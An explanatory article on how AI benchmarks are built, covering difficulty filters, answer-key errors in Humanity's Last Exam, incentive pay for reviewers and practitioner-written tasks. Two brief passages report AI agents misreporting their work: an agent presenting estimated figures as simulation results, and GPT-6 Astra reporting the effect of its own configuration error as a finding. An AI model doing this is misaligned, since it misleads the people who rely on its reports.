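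### How a filter hides the writers' contribution

Suppose experts and crowd workers each write 1,000 questions. A model answers 60% of the experts' questions correctly and 90% of the crowd's, so the experts' questions are harder for it. The researchers then keep only the questions the model got wrong, which leaves 400 from the experts and 100 from the crowd. The model now scores 0% on both sets, so a reader can't tell from these scores which group wrote the harder questions. To find out, the reader would need the model's scores before filtering, or the share of each group's questions that were kept.

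The filter also increases the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If 30 questions in each set of 1,000 have a wrong key and the model's answers never match those keys, all 30 will remain after filtering. Their share then rises from 3% of each set to 7.5% of the experts' remaining questions and 30% of the crowd's.

Expert involvement alone did not make the tasks in *APEX-Accounting* (2026) hard enough to separate leading models. Experts and software created the original pool of 599 tasks, and experts audited them over several rounds, but leading models still scored consistently high. The team therefore ranked groups of tasks by the scores of three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and built the benchmark from the ten hardest groups.

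A filter can also shape questions while people are still writing them. For *EuroExec* (2026), a handcrafted test of business decisions, two models attempted each question and a grader compared their answers with a checklist. The team accepted a question only if the models met at most 60% of the checklist on average over five attempts. Writers could revise and resubmit rejected questions, so the final difficulty reflects both their knowledge and their practice at getting past the filter. Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark, also screened its questions against leading models.

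A test can be very hard for models even if no experts wrote it. *DRBENCHER* (2026) is a program that generates questions combining web research with calculation and filters them with a language model. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, answered only 20% correctly. Human reviewers judged 76% of the questions valid. Even if the model failed every invalid question, it would have answered only about 26% of the valid ones correctly, so bad questions can't explain most of its failures.

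Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of filtering existing tests without writing new questions. They used each of 18 models as a filter in turn. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the items and removed the items that most of the classifiers answered correctly. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, with chance at about 33%.

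But the filtered tests were worse at comparing models. Stronger filters kept more of the items on which the original annotators had disagreed, and those items could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Model rankings changed with the filter, and almost every model fell several places when the filter used that model.

Some teams therefore treat failure by a model as a reason to check a question. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a test of architectural understanding, software generated 2,200 questions and four models tried to answer them. All four missed 147. The team manually reviewed these and another 866 that only one or two models had answered correctly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that when a weak model does better than a strong one on a question, the reference answer is often plausible but wrong.

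Filters also complicate comparisons between questions written by people and by models. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. Researchers generally preferred the model's edits because they followed the instructions better, but other models scored lower on the human versions. For DROP, this may be partly because the original writers could submit only questions that an earlier model failed, while the generated questions were not filtered this way.

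### Crowds writing against a live model

Before filters became a routine final step, several projects had crowd workers write questions while a model answered in real time. *Beat the AI* (2020) did this with three increasingly strong models, each time accepting only questions that the model got wrong.

In Nie, Williams and colleagues' *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Mechanical Turk workers read a passage and tried to write a statement that a model would misclassify as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. If the model classified the statement correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers checked the statements that the model misclassified. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and started another round.

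Workers without specialist training found many weaknesses in the models, but finding them became harder after the first round. Verified model errors fell from 18% of examples in the first round to between 8% and 9% in the next two. The average time needed to find each verified error rose from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 in the second, then fell to 284 in the third, which used more varied passages. The test sets contained only verified errors, so the first model necessarily scored zero on the first round's test set.

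Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this method into a public platform, *Dynabench*. They predicted that expert linguists would fool models much more often than crowd workers did, and would become essential as models improved. They also acknowledged that an *Adversarial NLI* example cost about $1.00 to create and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for an example in two earlier datasets.

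Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, a team of linguists and computer scientists, partly tested the prediction in *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022). They won a contest to fool a question-answering model, with a 62% success rate before official validation. That is well above the 34% verified error rate on Dynabench's own question-answering task, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The linguists could skip unpromising passages and spent five to ten minutes on each one they used, and no crowd group worked under the same conditions.

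Trick wording also contributed to their success. They wrote questions that readers could easily misread, such as "Who is the director of the movie directing?", and added details that pointed to a wrong answer. Kovatchev and colleagues consider such questions fair because people can understand them with enough time, but accept that some are unlikely in ordinary use.

Trying to fool a model adds much less difficulty than discarding the failed attempts. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions either normally or with a bonus for each one that fooled a model. They then built matched sets from the same passages and tested RoBERTa, which was not the model that the workers had tried to fool:

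| Set of questions | Exact answers by RoBERTa |
|---|---|
| Workers wrote normally | 32.7% |
| Workers tried to fool BERT, random sample | 28.6% |
| Workers tried to fool BERT, successes only | 7.3% |

The attempt to fool BERT lowered RoBERTa's score by about 4 points, and keeping only the successes lowered it by another 21.

Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, ran a similar experiment with multiple-choice questions. Several of them had worked on the 2021 trial, and they again chose participants after grading workers' sample questions. They then randomly assigned workers to write questions either without a model or against UnifiedQA, which answered in real time. After three failed attempts to make it answer incorrectly, a worker could still submit the question.

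The passages ranged from children's stories to arguments from graduate admission exams, but their source had no significant effect on question difficulty. The live model, UnifiedQA, had a large effect. The accuracy gap between people and the average of eight other models was 7.5 points without the live model and 18.3 points with it. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell the most, from 72.4% to 27.1%, while the average for the other models fell from 81.6% to 67.4%.

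On questions with high human agreement, the live model widened the gap by 12.7 points, from 8.8 to 21.5. In the 2021 trial, expert feedback widened it by at most 6.9 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different passages and models, but it suggests that crowd workers writing against a live model can add at least as much difficulty as expert feedback does.

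## Why do benchmarks written by experts contain wrong answers?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions, is the best-documented case of a benchmark with many wrong answers in its key. Specialists wrote the questions and other specialists reviewed them, but the audits that give an error rate put it between about 15% and 29%. HLE's difficulty filter probably explains some of the errors, because it kept questions with wrong keys along with hard ones. The short time reviewers had for each question explains others. Flat pay may also contribute by giving reviewers no reason to look harder, but there is less evidence for this.

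### How the organisers collected and checked the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, ran the project described in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

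Writers submitted each question with an answer and a written explanation. Software then tested the question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

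Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews, and the final set was chosen from the better questions in a second round. The organisers also had students solve a sample of questions in full and ran a bug bounty that invited the public to report errors. The public benchmark has 2,500 questions.

The weak point was the time allowed for checking answers. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify an explanation in full if that would take more than five minutes. A pharmacist could check the question about a child's dose of paracetamol in that time, but few people could check several pages of algebra so quickly. Reviewers could still judge whether a question was clear, original and at the right level. They also read the writer's solution instead of solving the problem independently, so a plausible mistake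 could persuade them as it had persuaded the writer.

The limit is understandable given the number of questions. Spending five minutes on each of 13,000 questions takes about 1,080 hours, while spending an hour on each would take 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person.

### What each audit counted as an error

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. The news site The Decoder summarised it in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. HLE's organisers later added their own estimates to a revised version of their paper. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team at Alibaba went through all 2,500 questions. In September 2026, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and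 colleagues) reported errors found while preparing physics questions for a different experiment.

| Audit | Questions checked | What counted as a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | The answer is wrong or misleading, judged against published research | About 29% |
| HLE's organisers | Sample from all subjects | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
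| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer | About 18% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | The team could not confirm the question and answer as released | 668 confirmed, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | The answer is incorrect or physically impossible | 16 questions |

FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes FutureHouse's result as 29 ± 3.7%, or about 25% to 33%. Conflict with published research is a good reason to doubt an answer, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong, because papers can be wrong and specialists can disagree. The figure also covers only two subjects, so it isn't direct evidence about mathematics, the largest subject in HLE.

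Much of the gap between FutureHouse's and the organisers' estimates may come from how they counted. Phan and colleagues put disagreement in biology, chemistry and health at about 18%, but it rises to 25%, close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range, if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count against a question.

Both ways of counting objections can misjudge a question. Suppose three reviewers check a question whose answer is correct, and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting by mistake. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, while the chance of two or more is under 1%. Rejecting questions after a single objection would therefore discard many that are correct. But if only one of the three has the background to notice that an answer is wrong, the question will pass under majority rule.

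### Why an unconfirmed answer may still be right

Only 27% of HLE's questions passed Zhai and colleagues' check without changes, but the audit does not show that the other 73% are wrong.

Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and explanation separately. Several AI models then made eight attempts at each problem. The team's own experts made the final decision, and they confirmed an item only when they had positive evidence that the question and answer were both sound. Zhai and colleagues chose this standard because they considered keeping a faulty question worse than losing a good one.

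Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections for items that looked repairable, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. In some of the 1,143 revised items, only the explanation changed, which doesn't affect a model's result because scoring normally ignores the explanation. Other repairs fixed notation. In computer science, formatting and notation made up about 95% of the faults in question wording.

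The 689 uncertain items are those the team could neither confirm nor repair with confidence. The repair stage covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually settle whether an answer is correct. Unconfirmed questions in other subjects generally stayed uncertain. Among the unconfirmed engineering and humanities questions, reviewers labelled roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers uncertain. These labels reflect the limits of the auditors' expertise at least as much as faults in the questions. Reviewers still judged the answers fully valid for about half of all the items that failed the first check.

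Jin and colleagues cite FutureHouse's 29% alongside a statement that only 26% of audited items passed unmodified, as if both figures came from one audit. The 26% matches HLE-Verified's result of 668 out of 2,500, but HLE-Verified applied a much stricter test to a different set of questions.

Some of the errors Zhai and colleagues corrected were plain mistakes. One medical question described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The answer key listed the reticular formation as the site of the damage, but the correct answer was the midbrain, where the nerve's nucleus lies. In a geometry problem, the formula in the answer key failed when the auditors tried it on small cases.

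Another correction is more debatable. Speculative decoding is a way to speed up a language model, in which a draft model proposes each word and the target model accepts it with probability

r = min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P terms are the probabilities that the models give to the word. The question asked how often the target would accept if both were the same model. The original key said less than 100%, because a graphics chip does the two calculations in different ways and gets slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, since identical models give a ratio of 1. Theirs is the better answer to a question about the algorithm, but an engineer who had measured a real system could defend the original. The fault lies partly in a question that did not say which it meant.

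Yeadon and colleagues found similar cases in physics. One question on metal fatigue depended on the maximum number of stress cycles, which the writer had assumed to be 10 million. One million is an equally standard choice, so a model could reason correctly and still be marked wrong. Three other questions were set in invented universes with their own physical laws, but the descriptions were too loose to determine a single answer. Writers trying to come up with questions that models cannot answer may be especially likely to produce ones like these.

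The 99 questions were not a random sample, because the researchers had excluded questions with images, multiple-choice questions and questions that needed only factual recall. If they had been, the 16 faulty answers would suggest an error rate between about 10% and 25%. The result is still useful because physicists read these problems closely enough to follow the argument, which the original reviewers often had no time to do.

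### How a difficulty filter concentrates errors

A filter that keeps only the questions models fail raises the share with wrong keys, and the increase is larger when the models fail fewer sound questions. If 50 of 1,000 submissions (5%) have a wrong key, and the models fail all of those but only 95 (10%) of the sound ones, the filter keeps 145 questions, and about 34% of them have a wrong key.

In general, if *e* is the share of submissions with a wrong key and *f* is the share of sound questions that the models fail, then the share of surviving questions with a wrong key is

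e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

Better models make *f* smaller, so a stronger filter leaves a dirtier benchmark even if the writers are as careful as before. With 5% of submissions wrong, the results are:

| Sound questions that the models fail | Surviving questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |

Reviewers can undo this only if they catch nearly all the faulty questions. In the example with 145 surviving questions, reviewers who caught half of the 50 faulty ones and rejected no sound ones would still leave an error rate of 21%. To get back to the original 5%, they would have to catch 45.

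HLE's writers need not have been careless for many of the questions that went to review to have wrong answers. The models failed about 13,000 of the 70,000 attempted questions, or 19%, and these went to review. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and the models failed them all, that would be 2,100 questions, or 16% of those reviewed. At 5%, the share would be 27%. These are rough calculations, since many attempts were probably new versions of the same question, and nobody has published the error rate before filtering.

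Wrong answers can enter a benchmark without anyone cheating when questions are accepted only if models fail them. If the models can answer a sound question, its writer has to make it harder or give up, but a question with a mistake in its answer key is accepted at once. The writer may then take the models' failure to match the key as a sign that the question is good.

The filter can also remove some questions with wrong answer keys, because a model may give the same wrong answer as the writer. It is therefore more likely to remove an error that comes from a common misconception than one that comes from an unusual slip.

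MMLU, an older collection of exam questions created without such a filter, offers a loose comparison. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of its questions contain errors, although the rate exceeds 50% in several subjects. MMLU's questions are also much easier to write and check than HLE's, so the filter cannot explain all of the difference in error rates.

### What happened to scores after the repairs

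Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after their repairs, averaging five attempts at each. The "changed items" in the table are those whose question or answer they altered. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | All items, before | All items, after | Changed items, before | Changed items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
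| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Scores on the changed items rose by 30 to 40 points and overall scores by about 8 to 12, so the errors had made every model look worse than it was. (For some models, the gains that Zhai and colleagues quote in their text differ from these by up to a point.)

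They had much less effect on the ranking. No model overtook another after the repairs, though some gaps narrowed. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap behind Claude Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 5.1 points to 2.4. The original HLE scores would therefore have misled a reader about how many expert questions a model could answer, but not about which of these models was strongest.

The two sets of gains also indicate roughly how many items had changes that could affect a score. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed items and 9.95 points overall. If nothing else affected its score, the changed items make up about 9.95 / 38.0, or 26%, of the total. The calculation gives almost the same figure for most of the other models. This is far below the 73% of items that the audit left unconfirmed, though some of the uncertain items may contain errors too.

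After the repairs, every model scored higher on the changed items than on the benchmark as a whole, by 14 points for Grok 4.1 Fast. This may be because many of these items were fairly easy questions that passed HLE's filter only because their answer keys were wrong. The gap could also come from the uncertain items, which may still have wrong keys that lower the overall score. The auditors also used AI models to suggest repairs, and although experts made the final choice, this could have shifted some new answers towards those that models tend to give.

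The faulty items also distorted calibration, a common measure that compares how confident a model is with how often it is right. On the items the auditors changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, where 0 is best. A model that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Models also became 2 to 11 points more confident on average after the auditors repaired faulty wording. An unusual drop in confidence might therefore help a team find badly worded questions, though it would be less useful for finding clear questions with a wrong key.

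### Why reviewers may have little reason to look harder

Jin and colleagues blame HLE's errors on incentives. They argue that writers were rewarded for questions that models got wrong, while reviewers on flat pay earned the same whether they checked an answer carefully or glanced at it. Both reviewers of a question may then approve it with little effort, an outcome Jin and colleagues call "lazy consensus".

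The audits did not test this explanation, and HLE's five-minute guideline for reviewers is a simpler one for at least some errors. Even a highly motivated reviewer who followed it would have let difficult mistakes through, so paying more for careful work helps only if reviewers also have time to do it.

Jin and colleagues designed a different payment scheme for their own benchmark, KINA, which they released in June 2026. KINA has 899 questions in 261 fields, and its team includes members of M-A-P, the group behind SuperGPQA. Two reviewers check each item without seeing each other's work. Both receive a base wage, and the one whose review scores higher also receives a bonus if that score meets a minimum. Without the minimum, one reviewer would receive the bonus even if both did poor work.

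Suppose a careful review costs a reviewer $20 more in time and effort than a careless one. On flat pay, the careful reviewer is simply $20 worse off. With a bonus *B*, careful work pays if it raises the chance of winning by enough:

B × (increase in the chance of winning) > cost of the extra effort

The increase depends on what the other reviewer does. If the other is careless, careful work might raise the chance of winning from 37% to 67%, a gain of 0.30. If the other is careful, it might raise it from 23% to 48%, a gain of 0.25. To make careful work worthwhile in both cases, the project must use the smaller gain. Jin and colleagues write the condition as

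B > ΔC / Δp_min

where ΔC is the extra cost of careful work and Δp_min is the smallest gain in the chance of winning. Here the bonus must exceed $20 / 0.25 = $80. A bonus of $100 would be worth at least $25 on average to a reviewer who switched to careful work, which is $5 more than the effort costs.

The scheme is fairly expensive. If both reviewers are careful, each wins 48% of the time, so the project pays an $80 bonus on 96% of items, or about $77 per item. The two reviewers' extra effort costs them only $40 combined. The project could recover some of the difference by lowering the base wage, if reviewers still accepted the work.

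Careful work also costs some reviewers more than others. KINA's theorem accounts for this with a function G, where G(x) is the share of reviewers whose extra cost is at most x. With a bonus of B and a minimum gain of Δp_min, the share of reviewers who work carefully is at least G(B × Δp_min). If costs are spread evenly between $0 and $40 and the minimum gain is 0.25, a bonus of $80 motivates at least half of the reviewers, and a bonus of $160 motivates all of them. Under flat pay, the model predicts that nobody with a positive extra cost will work carefully.

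The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- **Effort improves reviews.** For any standard of quality, a careful review is at least as likely to reach it as a careless one, and for some standards it is more likely.
- **Scores reflect quality.** The project sees a score that rises with the true quality of a review, plus random noise that is independent for each reviewer.
- **Reviewers are independent.** Their costs come from the same distribution, each knows only their own, and the quality of one person's review does not depend on the other's.
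- **Care improves the odds.** Δp_min must be above zero.

The scheme is most likely to fail on the last assumption. If scores are so noisy that careful work raises the chance of winning by only 0.05, the required bonus rises from $80 to $400. A threshold that almost nobody meets would have a similar effect. Someone also has to score the reviews reliably, which for HLE's hardest questions could be as difficult as checking the answers.

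The theorem requires a score for the quality of the review, but Jin and colleagues describe KINA's score as the sum of six ratings that reviewers give to the item itself, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical rigour. They call the score "validated" without explaining how. If the project did not check the ratings independently, a reviewer could improve the odds of a bonus by rating the item generously.

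Flat pay may also work better than the basic model predicts, because some people take pride in careful work and others want to be hired again. Jin and colleagues extend the theorem to include the second motive. If careless work raises the risk of losing future assignments by 2 percentage points, and those assignments are worth $500, a careless reviewer already expects to lose $10. The bonus then needs to cover only the remaining $10 of effort, which lowers the threshold from $80 to $40.

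The theorem also does not rule out collusion between reviewers who meet repeatedly, so KINA's team audited a random 5% to 10% of approved items and penalised both reviewers when it found a flaw.

### What KINA's review logs show

Jin and colleagues compared two periods in their records. They gave reviewers flat pay for the first 1,000 or so submissions, then introduced the bonus and the random audits at the same time.

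| Measure | Flat pay | Bonus and audits |
|---|---|---|
| Items that reviewers revised or rejected | 41% | 58% |
| Flaws that one reviewer caught and the other missed | 49% | 32% |
| Approved items that later failed an audit | 8.7% | 3.4% |

The results fit the theory. Revisions increased while audit failures fell by more than half, so reviewers seem to have become better at finding real flaws. The increase in revisions alone could have come from worse submissions or fussier reviewers, but worse submissions would probably have led to more audit failures too.

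It is much less clear that the bonus was the reason. The later reviewers may have been more experienced, or the team may have recruited better ones, and the writers and instructions may have changed too. The bonus also began at the same time as the audits and their penalties, so even if the new rules caused the improvement, we cannot tell from the logs which of them did. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that changes over time or in the pool of reviewers could explain the difference, and they call the figures preliminary.

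The audit figures may also rest on very few cases. If the team audited the flat-pay period at the later rate of 5% to 10%, it checked at most about 100 items, and 8.7% of those is about nine failures. But Jin and colleagues also say that period had no audit, so it is unclear how they obtained the 8.7%.

A randomised trial could settle most of this. The team would randomly assign reviewers from the same pool to flat pay or the bonus during the same weeks, give both groups a similar mix of items, and audit them at the same rate. To separate the effect of the bonus from that of the threat of a penalty, the team could add a third group that faced penalties but could not earn a bonus.

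Expert review under the bonus scheme missed some problems. Three AI judges then assessed the items, and the team spot-checked them by hand. About a third of the items needed at least one more round of changes before final acceptance, for example because a question no longer matched its answer options.

One of the sample questions that Jin and colleagues print still appears to have more than one right answer. It lists seven statements about the physics of colliding objects, and each answer option is a pair of statements. The answer key gives statements 1 and 2. But the calculation of a new speed in statement 4, 3 + (4 + 6) / 2 = 8, is correct. Statement 6, that values of 0.5 and 2 break a rule requiring the product of two quantities to be zero, is also correct. The option that pairs 4 with 6 therefore looks as good as the keyed answer. Jin and colleagues omit part of the question, so the full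 version may rule this option out.

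## Do experts make tests closer to real work?

A test question can have a correct answer even if nobody would ask it at work. Practitioners can supply tasks they have had to do in their jobs, and several recent benchmarks rely on them for this. But benchmark teams then simplify the tasks so that a model can attempt them alone and a grader can score them, which can make models look better or worse than they would on the job.

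### Three questions about authenticity

Authenticity involves three separate questions about an item:

- Does the task occur in practice?
- Are its files and constraints real?
- Did a person write it?

Pharmacists calculate children's doses of paracetamol, so a test question about this reflects a real task. But the child in the question may be invented, and the question leaves out the constraints of a real pharmacy, where the prescription may be hard to read and the doctor may not answer the phone. The question would also be written by a model, despite reflecting a real task, if the pharmacist asked a chatbot to draft it.

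A test item can be authentic in some ways but not others. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI products read real Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. For one part, experts chose the documents and drafted 120 questions that others in their field should find realistic. For the other, a language model generated questions about details such as charts and formulas, and people selected and edited them, leaving 902 questions.

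The best product scored about 59% on the experts' questions at its default setting, and a higher-tier version reached about 63%. Claude Opus 4.7 beat human annotators with general office skills on the generated questions in all three applications. The two sets tested different skills, since the experts' questions required analysis and most of the generated ones asked about a single detail. The results therefore don't show that experts write harder or more realistic questions than a model does.

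### How practitioners supply tasks

OpenAI asked professionals to build tasks from work they had produced. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 of these tasks in 44 occupations. Each contains a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work, which graders compare with a model's. The professionals needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of applicants got through.

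Experts in each occupation gave the tasks an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 for representativeness. This is fairly good evidence that the tasks occur in practice, although most of the project's reviewers came from the same pool as the writers.

Practitioners can judge whether a task is typical of their occupation, but not which occupations a benchmark should cover. OpenAI chose mainly digital occupations with high total wages, in sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that this is a mistake, because AI's impact is spread unevenly across the economy. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes fields such as chip design and biology. Their selection is suited to tracking the most advanced models, and OpenAI's to learning about office work in general.

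Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) goes further by asking experts to upload finished projects that took them days or weeks. It tests AI agents, systems that use software to carry out long tasks. For each project, the expert must supply a description, the input files, the software, the expected output and a way to score it. Reviewers accept the proposal or send it back, engineers turn accepted proposals into working tests, and a committee of experts checks the results.

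Sun and colleagues write that every task comes from a real project that a practitioner completed, but they list 530 of the 1,490 tasks as commissioned. These could still be based on earlier projects, though readers can't tell how many are. Some tasks also use materials from public papers and datasets. Most of the institutions on the contributor list are universities, and two are high schools, so some of the "industry experts" may be researchers or students rather than people who do the work for clients.

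*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) relies more on real files. It tests whether agents improve with experience, using 120 sets of five linked assignments that more than 50 experts helped create. The agents receive 23,981 input files, which the team describes as "real-world". But the assignments are ones a practitioner might encounter, which is a weaker standard than coming from a finished project. The agents also work in 19 simulated applications, which make the test easier to repeat but may lack the faults of real software.

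### One task from the factory to the score

One item in Agents' Last Exam comes from injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a mould. Before a manufacturer pays for the mould, an engineer can simulate how the plastic will fill it, cool and warp. The item uses Moldex3D, a commercial program for these simulations, and a mould that makes four parts at once.

The agent has to open the project, enter the settings, run the simulation and write the results to a file. The table compares this with what an engineer might have to do.

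| Stage | Engineer at work | Agent in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the model | Gets the design and prepares it for simulation | Opens a project that is ready to simulate |
| Choosing settings | Selects pressures and times, perhaps over several attempts | Copies them from a file |
| Reporting results | Decides which figures matter | Fills in a template |
| Using the results | Advises whether to change the mould | Gives no advice |

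A program checks that the results file exists and contains usable values. It then checks that each number, such as the clamping force, is within 1% of a hidden reference value from the simulation software. The agent must run a warping analysis, but none of the figures listed for scoring is for warping.

Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.476 out of 1. It navigated the software but estimated some figures instead of taking them from a completed simulation. A manufacturer might consider an estimate presented as a simulation result worse than a missing figure, so partial credit is arguably generous.

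The simplifications make automatic grading possible, and the need for automatic grading also affects which tasks are included. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because there is nothing definite to check. They prefer asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. Game studios presumably want original designs more often than copies, so a rule that makes scoring reliable can also make the tasks less typical of real work.

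GDPval avoids this problem by using professionals as graders, who can judge style and presentation as well as accuracy. Each comparison takes over an hour on average, and two graders agreed only 71% of the time, without correction for chance. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, private personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people, although such tasks take up much of the week for many professionals.

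### How realism changes the verdict

Patwardhan and colleagues tested one of these simplifications by removing details from GDPval's requests, such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The shortened requests averaged 42% of the original length. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The tasks were otherwise the same, so GPT-5's results on the original requests overstate how well it would do for a vaguer client. Professionals might also do worse with less information, but the experiment did not measure this.

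A realistic test would also include the time people spend checking a model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the total time as

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time an expert needs to review the result, w is the share of tasks on which graders prefer the model's work, and H is the time an expert needs to do the task alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109.

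GPT-5 took roughly 4.5 minutes, about 90 times as fast as a person, and won 39% of comparisons. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the process is only 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the process was slower than an expert working alone. Both models are now old, and the same formula gives a speed-up of about 2.1 for a model that takes as long as GPT-5 but wins 80% of comparisons.

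In the formula, an expert redoes every task on which the model's work loses. This is probably too pessimistic, because other graders rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losses as bad or catastrophic, and many of the rest were usable. But the formula leaves out the damage from a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

Different tests can also give very different results for models from the same period. In 2025, graders judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of GDPval comparisons. The same year, Scale AI reported that the best agent could automate only 2.5% of a set of complete freelance projects. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or had faulty files. The freelance projects may have been harder than GDPval's tasks, so realism may not explain the whole difference.

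Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. Its researchers chose tasks they do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the models by the standard they expect of employees. The first round included 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

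A score of 65% still meant a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the result of its own error as an important finding about the models. Such a report could meet many criteria for structure and presentation and still reach a false conclusion.

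In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's multi-benchmark index. A company choosing between them from the index alone would have missed this difference.

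The result partly reflects which tasks Epoch kept. It had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Removing tasks that models pass filters for difficulty, which makes "no task passed" a less striking result. A few tasks from one research group are also weak evidence about nursing or law. The test's main strength is that the people who set the standard also have to use the work.

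### Twelve accountants and a tax adviser's deadline

Mercor, the company behind APEX-Accounting, reached almost the opposite conclusion. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a test in which 12 licensed accountants attempted simplified versions of the benchmark's tasks. In each of four exercises, they searched a company's files for the right figures, did the calculations and produced a table of results. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in less than ten minutes.

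Barton calls the participants "junior accountants", but they averaged about five and a half years of experience, more than GDPval's minimum for its experts. Their low scores suggest that the exercises differed from the job, since few employers would keep an accountant who got most of the month-end figures wrong.

Barton gives several reasons why they might have. The tasks began as attempts to defeat AI models, so they included requirements that were easy to miss and depended on one another. For example, overlooking one invoice that affects six of ten answers would lose 60% of the marks. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company from earlier months. One task author considered the traps realistic and attributed the results to the conditions and the scoring.

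The study is therefore good evidence that models can search files and follow detailed instructions better than many accountants can under these conditions. Barton acknowledges that it does not measure how well models talk to clients or decide which questions to ask.

Mercor also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it recruits experts and sells data to AI developers. Barton argues that some new benchmark tasks take many experts tens of hours to build, which is the kind of work Mercor sells. The scores still count as evidence, but they would be more convincing if a group without a commercial interest replicated them.

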